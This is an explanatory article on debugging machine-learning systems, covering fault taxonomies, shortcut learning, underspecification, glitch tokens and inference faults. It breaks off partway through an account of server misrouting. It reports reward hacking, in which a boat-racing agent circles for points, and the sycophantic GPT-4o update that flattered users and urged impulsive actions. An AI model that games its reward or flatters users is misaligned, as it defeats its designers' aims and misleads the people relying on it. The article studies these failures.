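# Unexpected behaviour in machine-learning systems: why it is hard to debug, and what it means for trust in AI that writes software

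## What counts as a bug in a learned system

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer derives a program's behaviour from examples or scores instead of from rules written by a programmer. Email services use it to catch spam, banks to flag odd payments, and hospitals to read scans. Large language models, which produce text one fragment at a time, are made the same way, and people now use them to write other software. All of these systems sometimes do things that neither their users nor their builders expected. People usually call this a bug, but programmers settled the meaning of that word long before learned systems became common, and it fits these systems badly.

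The word "bug" can mean either a failure or a fault. A failure is an output or action that observably differs from what someone wanted. A fault is the underlying cause, which may be in code, data, a prompt or a setting. Debugging means tracing a failure to its fault and removing that fault. It also requires a specification, a statement of what the system should do that is precise enough to judge its outputs by.

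### Ordinary debugging

Suppose a baker's email service sends an invoice from her new flour supplier to the spam folder. A programmer wrote the spam filter by hand to this specification: reject a message if the sender's domain is on the blocklist, and deliver everything else. The supplier is not on the blocklist, so the rejection is clearly a failure. The programmer runs the same message through the filter and gets the same rejection. She steps through the code and finds a comparison that checks only whether the sender's domain ends in a blocked name. The filter rejected the supplier, Flourmill, because the blocklist includes a fraudulent firm called Mill. The programmer makes the code compare the whole name, confirms that the message is now delivered, and adds it to the filter's tests so that they will catch the fault if it returns.

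Several things made her job easier. She could tell from the specification that the program had failed, and she could reproduce the failure on demand. The fault was in a specific line of code that a person had written and another person could read. Her fix changed only one thing, and she could confirm with a test that it worked.

### What training changes

Now let the filter be a learned one. People still write code, but what they write is a training procedure. They choose a model, here a formula that takes in a message and puts out a probability of spam. The formula contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. They collect past messages and label each one "spam" or "wanted". They also choose an objective, usually a penalty L (the "loss") that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the labels. The training code then goes through the messages in small batches and changes every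 weight w by the rule

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

which nudges the weight in whatever direction lowers the penalty. The number η, the learning rate, sets the size of the nudge. After many passes the penalty stops falling, and the weights that remain are the filter. No person wrote them.

When this filter rejects the invoice, the programmer has no faulty comparison to find. In a small model she can at least see that "invoice" and "payment" each pushed the score up. In a large one the effect of any single weight depends on many others, and *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022) notes that people can hardly debug behaviour that training has encoded in weights. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that the code that builds a network can be free of bugs while the network still misbehaves, because someone misconfigured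 a learning parameter or trained it on unrepresentative data. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) had already pointed out that when a program is produced from data, a bug in the program can result from a fault in the data.

### How a language model is built and served

A language model goes through this kind of training several times, with different data and a different objective each time. Suppose the email service replaces its filter with a language model that reads each message and answers "spam" or "wanted".

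In the first stage, pre-training, the developer splits an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and trains the model to predict each token from those before it. The weights come to reflect grammar, many facts, and the text's errors and gaps. If the text included few business letters in the supplier's language, the model may handle the invoice badly.

Supervised fine-tuning follows: further training on example answers, which the model learns to imitate. If the people who wrote the examples marked every request for payment as spam, the model will do likewise. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers of its own and receives a score for each, from a person, an automatic check or another model. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. This score is the reward signal. A signal that pays well for caught spam and charges little for lost mail pushes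 the model towards rejecting whatever is doubtful. (A model may also learn to score well without doing what the designers meant the score to capture, which is known as reward hacking.)

More can go wrong after training, when the developer normally freezes the weights and puts the model into service. The developer places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every user's message, and one line in it about distrusting strangers who ask for money could be enough to send the invoice to the spam folder. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling step usually draws one token using those probabilities. If "spam" has a probability of 0.55 and "wanted" 0.45, the same invoice will go to the spam folder on some tries and to the inbox on others. The harness is the software that manages the model's prompt, memory, tools and settings. If it cuts off long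 messages, it may remove the order number that would have shown the invoice to be genuine.

The fault behind one lost invoice could therefore be in any of six places, and often one company controls the training while another writes the prompt and the harness. For *Rethinking Issue Resolution for AI/ML Systems*, Adnan, Rahman and colleagues (2026) read 100 closed issue reports from four open-source projects. Of the 64 issues that concerned machine-learning components, 28 required changes outside the production code. In AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks, developers resolved one issue by redesigning the prompts and adjusting the model's context. But 17 of the 28 repairs were library updates or changes to build and runtime configuration, which are also familiar in ordinary software. Only 11 changed data, prompts or hyperparameters (training settings that people choose,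 such as the learning rate).

### Three complaints under one name

"The filter has a bug," says the baker. She could be describing any of three situations.

Unexpected behaviour may come from a coding fault. For example, the training code might strip the formatting from every message while the live filter leaves it in, so that the model receives a kind of input that was absent from its training data. A programmer can find the wrong line of code. Faults like this are common even in machine-learning projects. When Humbatova and colleagues inspected a random sample of 100 bug-related items from projects built on deep-learning libraries, 97 concerned generic programming errors unrelated to deep learning. Other faults are specific to machine learning and can occur without raising an error or warning. One developer told the same researchers about a program that ran even though its data had loaded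 with the dimensions in the wrong order.

Or the model may have learned the wrong thing from its training data. In the service's old mail, nearly every invoice from an unknown address was fraudulent, so training produced a filter that treats the combination as spam. The code is right and the penalty is low. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) describes a medical case from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Developers trained models to tell Covid-positive chest scans from a control group, but the common dataset that supplied the controls consisted of children's scans, so the models learned to tell adults from children. Such a model would perform very well on more data of the same make-up, because the objective rewarded any feature that separated the two groups of scans, and age was highly effective at separating them.

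The remaining possibility is that the specification never included the baker's expectation. Perhaps the service's written policy requires labellers to mark as spam any request for payment from a sender with no history. The filter then applies the policy exactly, and the policy doesn't take into account what this particular customer ordered last week. The baker sees a failure even though the filter meets its specification.

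Researchers do not agree on whether trouble on the user's side belongs in a count of bugs at all. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied AI agents, systems in which a model plans and uses tools over many steps, and treated user mistakes as noise when they put together their collection of faults. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026), on the other hand, made "User Misuse" one of five categories of root cause for 409 bugs. Misuse is not quite the same as an unmet expectation, though the line is thin: a person who sets up a tool wrongly usually expected something of it that the documentation failed to correct. (The same study has a category for faulty documentation.)

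The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A coding fault is fixed by changing the code, and mislearning by changing the data or the objective. If the policy itself is the problem, more training on the same labels would make the filter follow it more closely and leave the baker worse off. Somebody has to change the specification or tell her that the service does not do what she hoped.

### Who decides whether an output is right

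All of this requires a way to decide whether an output is right, which software testers call a test oracle. The oracle can be a known answer, a rule, a test or a person. For the hand-written filter, it was the blocklist. For the learned filter, it is usually a set of messages that people have labelled and that the developers keep out of training. The labellers can make mistakes, and they cannot know the right label for some messages. For example, only the baker knows that she ordered flour.

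The problem is older than machine learning. The software engineer Christian Kästner, in the lecture slides *Model Quality*, quotes Weyuker's 1982 remark that people who write a program to find out an answer would not need the program if they already knew the answer. With machine learning, this once awkward class of programs has become the normal case. In *Machine Learning in Production*, Kästner (2025) compares two functions. One computes tax deductions, and its description refers to a section of the tax code, so one programmer can write it and another can rely on it without looking inside. The other transcribes speech, and its description tells the programmer to return the text spoken in an audio file. That description conveys the purpose but does not settle whether a transcript should keep the hesitations, or how many misheard words are too many. Kästner argues that people turn to machine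 learning precisely because they do not know how to specify such a function.

Developers therefore judge the component by whether it works well enough, on average, for a given use, rather than by whether it is correct. A single failure no longer shows that the component falls short of its specification. If the service promises the baker that its filter will sort 99.9% of messages correctly, the filter can meet that standard and still missort one message in a thousand, which may be her invoice.

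Kästner rightly treats the difference from ordinary software as a limited one, since complete formal specifications are rare there too and engineers have long built safe systems out of unreliable parts. But when the description of an ordinary function is vague, a programmer can still read its code, whereas with a learned component the vague description and the test results may be all the programmer has. Language models add to the difficulty because a request for a summary or for advice has many acceptable answers, and nobody can list them beforehand.

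### The faults that developers report and the faults that research addresses

To find out what goes wrong in practice, Humbatova and colleagues examined 1,059 GitHub items and discussions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. All concerned software built with TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, three widely used deep-learning libraries. They also interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. After setting aside generic programming errors, they sorted the remaining 375 instances into 92 types of fault under five headings.

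| Heading | What it covers | How it might look in the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Type of model, its layers and structure | The model is too simple to weigh "invoice" against a valid order number |
| Tensors and inputs | Data of the wrong shape, type or format | The message body arrives in a format that the model cannot use |
| Training | Data quality, preprocessing, hyperparameters, loss, testing | Labellers marked genuine invoices as spam |
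| GPU usage | Errors in using the graphics processors that do the arithmetic | Parallel processes share data incorrectly |
| API | Misuse of a library's functions | The code omits a call that the library requires |

The online material and the interviews revealed very different faults. Arrays of the wrong shape came up 21 times online and 5 times in the interviews. A shortage of training data never came up online but came up 14 times in the interviews, and wrong labels came up once online and 12 times in the interviews. The researchers' explanation is that people do not take training problems online because posting a question or opening an issue does not usually solve them. Anyone who studies only public bug reports will therefore mostly see faults that resemble ordinary software bugs. In a follow-up survey of 21 other developers, 95% had encountered faults in training data, and most of those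 respondents rated them critical and laborious to fix. The survey was small, and the taxonomy has no categories for prompts or sampling because it predates today's language models. Researchers still use the taxonomy, for instance in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025).

In *A Systematic Survey on Debugging Techniques for Machine Learning Systems*, Nguyen, Tian and colleagues (2025) used the same taxonomy to measure which faults the research literature addresses. They searched leading software-engineering and AI venues, narrowed 486 papers to 96 that offered or applied a debugging technique and tested it on real-world faults, and matched each paper to the fault types it addressed. Counting a type as covered if at least one paper addressed it, they found that 48% of the types were covered and 46.9% were not. They also counted how often each type had occurred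 in the GitHub issues and interviews behind the taxonomy. Research had not addressed the faults in 52.6% of the GitHub issues or 70.3% of the problems that practitioners raised in interviews. Papers concentrated on model structure and training settings. Data preparation and correct use of libraries, which frequently gave developers trouble, had received little or no attention.

These percentages are easy to misread. The survey compares research published up to 2024 with issues and interviews from 2019 or earlier, and it gives no estimate for language models. It counts a fault as addressed if even one paper covers it, which suggests that the true gap was wider, but its search was confined to academic venues and so missed any tools practitioners had built for themselves. Sorting the faults also involved judgement, and wrong labels are listed among both the covered and the uncovered faults.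 The direction of the result is more believable than the exact percentages. It also fits the finding by Humbatova and colleagues that data problems surfaced mainly in interviews, since the interviews show the larger gap.

Nguyen and colleagues added an entry for faulty weights to the taxonomy because some of the papers they collected repair weights directly. The original taxonomy has no such entry, and they note that weights by convention do not count as part of the system under repair, since the training algorithm sets them. Whether the baker's invoice went astray because of the weights or because of the data that produced them depends partly on which one someone intends to fix.

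### Why the search is longer

Enam's essay *Why is machine learning 'hard'?* gives a simple picture of how these extra locations make debugging harder. In ordinary software, a programmer looks for mistakes along two dimensions, the algorithm and its implementation. Machine learning adds the model and the data. In the learned spam filter, the update rule might have the wrong sign (algorithm), the code might compute a feature of the message incorrectly (implementation), the formula might be unable to express the distinction that matters (model), or the labels might be wrong (data). If each dimension has n ways to go wrong, two dimensions give n² combinations and four give n⁴, so when n is 10, the number of combinations rises from 100 to 10,000.

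Enam calls this "exponentially" harder. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but if exactly one thing is wrong, the number of possible causes only doubles, from 20 to 40. The exponential count applies when several faults are present at once and fixing one brings no visible improvement because another still holds the system back. Enam also points out that machine learning provides extra clues to guide the search, such as plots of the loss and statistics on intermediate results. However, a language model in service has further dimensions to search, including its prompt, sampling settings and harness.

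Slow feedback makes debugging harder still. A programmer who edits a web page sees the result at once, whereas a change to a training run may take hours or days to show its effect. Developers respond by running many experiments in parallel, but Enam observes that they then cannot use the results of one experiment to design the next. Symptoms can also be misleading. In one of Enam's early projects, the loss kept falling but jumped back up every so often, which looked like a problem with the data. After much trial and error, the cause turned out to be code that did not shuffle the training examples properly.

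## How training produces behaviour nobody asked for

A programmer could find and correct the code that failed to shuffle Enam's training examples. Often the code has no such bug, because the fault is in what the developers chose to score or in the data.

### A score that stands in for a goal

Reinforcement learning trains a program to maximise a number, but a designer's goal is rarely a number, so the designer picks something measurable that usually goes along with the goal. The standard historical example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners, most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and gives no direct reward for progress around it. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect how well a boat raced, and trained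 a program to maximise it.

The program found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It steered in a large circle there, timing its turns to hit each target just as it came back. Along the way it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It scored on average 20% higher than human players without needing to finish the race.

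Suppose a boat earns 1,000 points for finishing the race and 60 for each turn round the lagoon. A boat that keeps circling overtakes the finisher's score on its seventeenth turn, with 1,020 points. Training favours the higher total, so it will favour circling if the game lasts long enough. This is a clear case of reward hacking. The learning algorithm worked correctly and found a higher-scoring strategy than the designers had thought of.

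Designers often add rewards along the way because a program rewarded only at the finish line gets very little guidance. DeepMind (2020) used the same boat to explain the risk: unless the extra rewards are "potential-based", they can change which behaviour scores best. A potential-based scheme gives every position on the course a value, then rewards the boat when it moves to a higher value and penalises it when it moves to a lower one. A boat that circles back to its starting point earns nothing overall (ignoring any discount on later rewards), because the gains and losses cancel out. The CoastRunners targets, by contrast, gave the boat new rewards on every circuit.

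*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* examines mathematically whether a more careful choice of score could remove the problem. A stand-in score is unhackable if raising it can never lower the score the designer cares about. When a program may choose among all possible ways of behaving, including random mixtures of actions, a pair of scores can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a program can learn nothing from a constant score. With a finite set of behaviours, however, useful unhackable pairs always exist. Even a score that could be hacked in principle may still work well on the behaviours that training reaches.

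In 2016 OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. That is plausible, since anyone watching can see that the boat is not racing. But human approval is also a measurable stand-in for the intended goal, and in 2025 it contributed to a failure in a much more widely used system.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please the user at the expense of honesty or good sense. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced their negative emotions.

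OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and it built them all in much the same way. Its staff tested many small changes to the training process separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. The training consisted of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it. The weight given to each signal shaped the model's behaviour.

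The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

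An invented example shows how several harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. A user asks what the model thinks of a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. Let approval count for a share w of the total reward and quality for the remaining 1 − w. Then

honest answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

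flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two totals are equal when 0.6w = 0.2, which makes w one third. Below that the honest answer earns more, and above it the flattering one does. Now suppose that w starts at 0.2 and that two teams each propose a change that adds 0.1. Either change alone brings w to 0.3, and honesty still wins by 0.71 to 0.69. With both changes w is 0.4, and flattery wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Each team could have tested its own change thoroughly and found no harm in it. (Real training would not flip so neatly, because every question has its own pair of answers and its own tipping point.)

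Before release, OpenAI evaluated the combined model offline on fixed sets of tasks covering areas such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new model while others kept the old one, and the first group seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged the A/B test partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and it had just trained the model to get thumbs-up. The good result was therefore weak evidence that the answers had improved, since a more flattering model would also have produced it.

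The only warning came from the experienced staff who talk to each new OpenAI model before launch, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its published guidelines for model behaviour, the Model Spec, discouraged it. Yet no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, so the company had no test oracle for that part of its specification.

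OpenAI then had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's unease. It launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The release finished on Friday 25 April. Staff monitored early use over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as they had expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which required no retraining and so quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

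This account is valuable because developers seldom describe a failed launch in such detail, but it is the company's own and contains no measurements. OpenAI did not publish how much weight each reward signal had, or an ablation, which would have removed one change at a time to see which mattered. Its first and shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account attributed it to the combination of changes, and said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases but that there was no evidence of a broad effect. User feedback is a likely cause in both accounts, but how much of the shift it produced is unknown.

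Afterwards OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said that behaviour problems could block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before general release. These changes should help with sycophancy, but they would help less with an unwanted trait that no evaluation measures. OpenAI acknowledged that its evaluations would not catch everything.

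### Shortcuts

A model trained on labelled examples, without a reward signal, can also learn the wrong thing. More than one rule can fit the examples, and the model may learn one that the developers never considered. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such cases as shortcuts, which it defines as decision rules that perform well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real use.

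In a simple demonstration, researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed the same pattern, but when the researchers put the shapes in other positions, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing. It had learned where each shape appeared but nothing useful about what it looked like. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, because the moons were smaller. Nothing in those pictures indicated that shape was what mattered, although people take that for granted.

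Similarly, a classifier that successfully detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token that the hospital placed in the picture. Because some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others, the classifier could guess the diagnosis fairly well from the hospital alone.

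Ordinary testing can miss this. Suppose two classifiers sort photographs of cows from those of camels. One uses the animal's shape, while the other uses the background and labels grass "cow" and sand "camel". The test set has 500 photographs of each animal, with 475 of the cows on grass and 475 of the camels on sand. The background classifier gets those 950 right and the other 50 wrong, so it scores 95%. The shape classifier also scores 95%, because 50 of the animals are blurred or half hidden. Anyone who sees only the scores will think the classifiers are equally good.

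Then a customer uses both classifiers on photographs in which each animal stands on grass half the time and on sand half the time. The shape classifier still scores 95%, but the background classifier gets 250 cows and 250 camels right, or 50%, which is no better than chance. A developer could have noticed the problem by looking through the background classifier's errors in the original test, because all 50 were animals in unusual places. There was no such clue with the stars and moons, because position predicted the shape in every picture.

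The usual way of making a test set can hide the shortcuts a model has learned. Developers collect one body of data, set aside a random portion, often 20%, and train on the rest, so any accidental pattern in the data will appear in both portions. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) found that systems for detecting fake news and sarcasm had used text length as a shortcut, including in Urdu, where nobody had reported the problem before. The paper recommends testing a model on at least one separately collected dataset without further training, and checking whether its accuracy holds when length no longer predicts the answer.

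The customer's photographs are an example of distribution shift, a change in the data between training and use. Such a shift often exposes a shortcut that had done no visible harm until then. The baker's email service would undergo a distribution shift if it had served private individuals for years and then began to sell accounts to small businesses. Invoices from unknown senders, once nearly always fraudulent, would now mostly be genuine. The filter would still apply the same rule to them, but the rule would now be wrong most of the time.

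More data does not reliably solve this. Cows spend most of their time on grass, so a collection a hundred times larger will have the same pattern, and Geirhos and colleagues report that even very large and varied datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts. Data that breaks the pattern, such as images of cows on beaches, does help, but someone has to suspect the pattern before they can collect such data on purpose.

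### Equal scores, different models

In the example with the cows and camels, a developer could blame the training data for favouring the background. But the same data and code can produce models that differ in important ways. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Some of these models may behave well in use and others badly, and a developer cannot use the test scores to choose between them.

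*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) summarises how researchers at Google demonstrated underspecification. They trained fifty image classifiers with the same code on the same pictures, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order in which training examples arrive. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the fifty models performed practically the same. The researchers then tested the models on copies of the photographs that they had pixelated, blurred or altered in brightness or contrast. On some of these tests, accuracy varied between models by orders of magnitude more than it had on the clean photographs. A model's accuracy on one kind of alteration was also a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

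The same thing happened in medical imaging, where the stakes are higher. When models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina were tested on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, the seed made more difference than expected from the standard test. Models that classified skin conditions had similar overall accuracy from seed to seed, but their accuracy for patients of particular skin types varied more. In text models, the seed affected how much predictions relied on associations between gender and occupation.

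The random seed determined how well the medical model worked with a new camera, though nobody would have chosen a medical product by its seed. D'Amour and Heller attribute this to a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those that training enforces. Standard training enforces little besides accuracy on held-out data. If the model also has to work with other cameras or serve all patients equally well, developers have to think of those requirements and test for them separately.

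Underspecification makes debugging harder because retraining a model on the same data with a new seed can change its behaviour, whereas rebuilding a hand-written program from the same source code produces the same program. After retraining, a developer may find that the failure has disappeared without learning what caused it or knowing what else has changed.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated the image test with larger models pre-trained on 300 million pictures, varying the seed only in the fine-tuning stage. However, those models date from 2020 or earlier, and today's language models are far larger.

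### Whether larger language models still take shortcuts

A person answers "Where is Paris located?" from the meaning of the words. A language model could instead reach the right answer by associating that type of sentence with geography and supplying the country that goes with Paris. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether models do this and whether larger ones do it less.

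The researchers took facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works, and gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern, meaning a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The wording was too general to show what the fact was about. A sentence linking a place to its country, for example, might state only that the place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the country. They used 21,606 such examples to fine-tune versions of OLMo-2, a family of openly published language models, with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights, all already pre-trained on ordinary text.

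Then they tested each model on the same facts, phrased either in the sentence pattern that training had paired with them or in a pattern from a different subject area. A model that relied on meaning should have done about equally well on both, since either sentence just links two names. The researchers also replaced key words with synonyms, antonyms that spoiled the meaning, or random words of the same grammatical type, and tried paraphrases with a new sentence structure. The table shows the share of correct answers for the versions trained to follow instructions.

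| Weights | Test wording | Usual pattern | Borrowed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | As in training | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| 1 billion | Antonyms | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 1 billion | Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 7 billion | As in training | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 7 billion | Antonyms | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 7 billion | Paraphrase | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 13 billion | As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| 13 billion | Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
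| 13 billion | Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With the wording used in training, a sentence pattern borrowed from another subject area lowered the models' accuracy by 41 to 54 percentage points, and the largest model lost the most. Putting antonyms into the usual pattern hardly lowered accuracy, although it made the sentences nonsensical. Larger models did better on paraphrases, with accuracy rising from 0.53 to 0.84, but much of that gain disappeared when the facts came from another subject area. Shaib and colleagues conclude that neither size nor instruction training reduced the reliance on sentence patterns. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers "France" to the gibberish "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but these models gave the expected answer at most 24% of the time when random words filled the usual pattern.

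This is good evidence that a language model will pick up such a shortcut if the training data contains one. It is weaker evidence of how often ordinary training data contains one, because the researchers added the shortcut themselves and a model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards. So they also tested models as their developers had released them, using tasks such as judging whether a short message is positive or negative. When the instructions contained synonyms, OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 0.85 on familiar patterns to 0.48 on unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.69 to 0.36. Llama-4-Maverick, a large model from Meta, scored 0.33 on both.

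The results for the released models are less certain, because the researchers did not know which patterns went with which examples in training. Instead, they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar if it did not. This sorting accounts for some of the drop, since any model that is sensitive to phrasing, for whatever reason, will do worse on variations of the prompts it had already failed. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on the relevant data. They also did not test any reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and are now used for much of the most demanding work.

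Other recent research assumes the problem persists and tries to measure or reduce it. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) studied five known shortcuts in question answering, including a preference for answers of a certain length and for answers that share words with the question. It measured a model's reliance on each by how far accuracy dropped on questions where the shortcut did not work. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) changes a model's input rather than the model itself. A second model rewrites each input so that the suspect feature takes different values, and the method averages the first model's predictions over the rewritten versions. The best version of this method performed nearly as well as models fine-tuned on balanced data. But the right weights for the average depend on the original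 training data, which users of a model usually cannot see. Someone must also already know which feature to rewrite.

Evidence up to 2026 indicates that language models with up to 13 billion weights take shortcuts when the data makes them possible, and that size makes little difference within that range. The published experiments don't establish whether the same is true of the largest current models.

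### Glitch tokens

Shortcuts come from patterns in the training data. A model can also fail because the data contained almost no examples of something. The oddest known cases are glitch tokens, which are entries in a language model's vocabulary that make it misread or misreport ordinary input.

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reported the first glitch tokens, in GPT-2 and GPT-3. When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", one of these tokens, a GPT-3 model replied with "distribute". Some tokens led to insults, and many produced varying answers at settings that should have made the output the same every time. By 14 February 2023 OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, but the behaviour persisted in other versions of its models.

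The problem arises because developers build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, before they train the language model. Most tokenizers start from very small units and repeatedly merge neighbouring pairs that occur often in a sample of text, so a frequent string ends up as a single token. The developers then fix this vocabulary and train the model, commonly on a different selection of text. If a string was frequent in the tokenizer's sample but is almost absent from the training text, its token hardly ever appears in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) identifies this disconnect as the source of the problem and reports it in a variety of models.

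Training changes each weight in proportion to ∂L/∂w, the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Every token has its own row of weights, called an embedding, which represents it at the model's input. If a token does not occur in a batch of training text, its input embedding has no effect on the model's predictions for that batch, so the derivative is zero and the loss does not change those weights. The embedding of a token that never occurs keeps its random initial values, or shrinks towards zero if the training procedure steadily reduces all weights. When a user later types that token, the rest of the model receives an embedding that training never made meaningful.

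Newer models have glitch tokens too. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* describes how GPT-5, asked to repeat a string of Cyrillic letters, replied with an unrelated-looking word in Malayalam. The same post reports that gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with published weights and the same family of tokenizer as GPT-5, has about 936 tokens with unusually small embeddings that had probably never occurred in training. Most were placeholders that OpenAI had reserved for special purposes, so users would be unlikely to type them. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

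Tang and colleagues give an example in which a single space changed a model's answer. When a user wrote "fort awesome" as two words, the model described an icon library. When the user wrote "fortawesome", which is a single token, the model described a game about building forts. The information about the library was in the model, but the one-word spelling did not retrieve it. This was a silent failure, because the answer read well and no error message appeared.

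Estimates of how common glitch tokens are depend heavily on the definition. Tang and colleagues asked each model to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters, and called a token a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. By that definition, 17.17% of the tokens in Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary and 11.86% of those in Qwen3.8-27B's were glitches. These figures certainly include many tokens that the models had seen often in training, because language models receive whole tokens and can miscount the letters even in common words. *Fishing for Magikarp* uses a much narrower definition, a token that is nearly or fully absent from training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) also attributes glitch tokens to too few occurrences in the training text, and contrasts them with groups of objectionable words that seem to have affected another Qwen model because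 they occurred too often.

Because the trouble begins with the way the tokenizer splits text, Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rules that produced the glitch tokens, so that the model would receive each string in smaller pieces. This repaired 37% of the faulty tokens in the Llama model and 41% in the Qwen model. But the tokenizer builds longer tokens out of shorter ones, so removing the rule for the glitch token "rastructure" also prevented it from forming "Infrastructure", which had worked well. Between 6% and 10% of the sound tokens now failed, and because there were far more sound tokens than faulty ones, both models ended up with more faulty tokens than before.

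The researchers' own method leaves the tokenizer unchanged. For each known glitch token, it searches in advance for a sequence of other tokens that spells the same text and that the model handles correctly. It substitutes that sequence only where the glitch token appears in the input. Across ten models, this repaired an average of 85.10% of the faulty tokens and broke none of the sound ones. The underlying gap in training remains because the glitch token's embedding is unchanged, but the model no longer receives that token.

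## Faults in the software that runs the model

Tang and colleagues repaired glitch tokens by altering the text on its way into the model, without changing the model's weights. The software around a model can also make its answers worse while the weights stay the same. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference, and at a large provider it takes a lot of ordinary code. A router picks a server for each request, a compiler turns the model's arithmetic into instructions for a particular chip, a sampler draws the tokens, and a harness determines what text the model receives. A fault in any of these gives the user a worse answer, and the user cannot tell whether the software or the model is to blame.

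Providers seldom describe such faults in detail. Two of the fullest accounts come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

### Misrouted requests and stray characters

In early August 2025 some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, and the company began investigating only in late August, when the reports had become frequent and persistent. Its engineers found three faults. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and offers it both directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, so a fault could affect only some users.

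One fault was in the routing of requests to servers. Anthropic had set up servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. From 5 August, some ordinary, short requests went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

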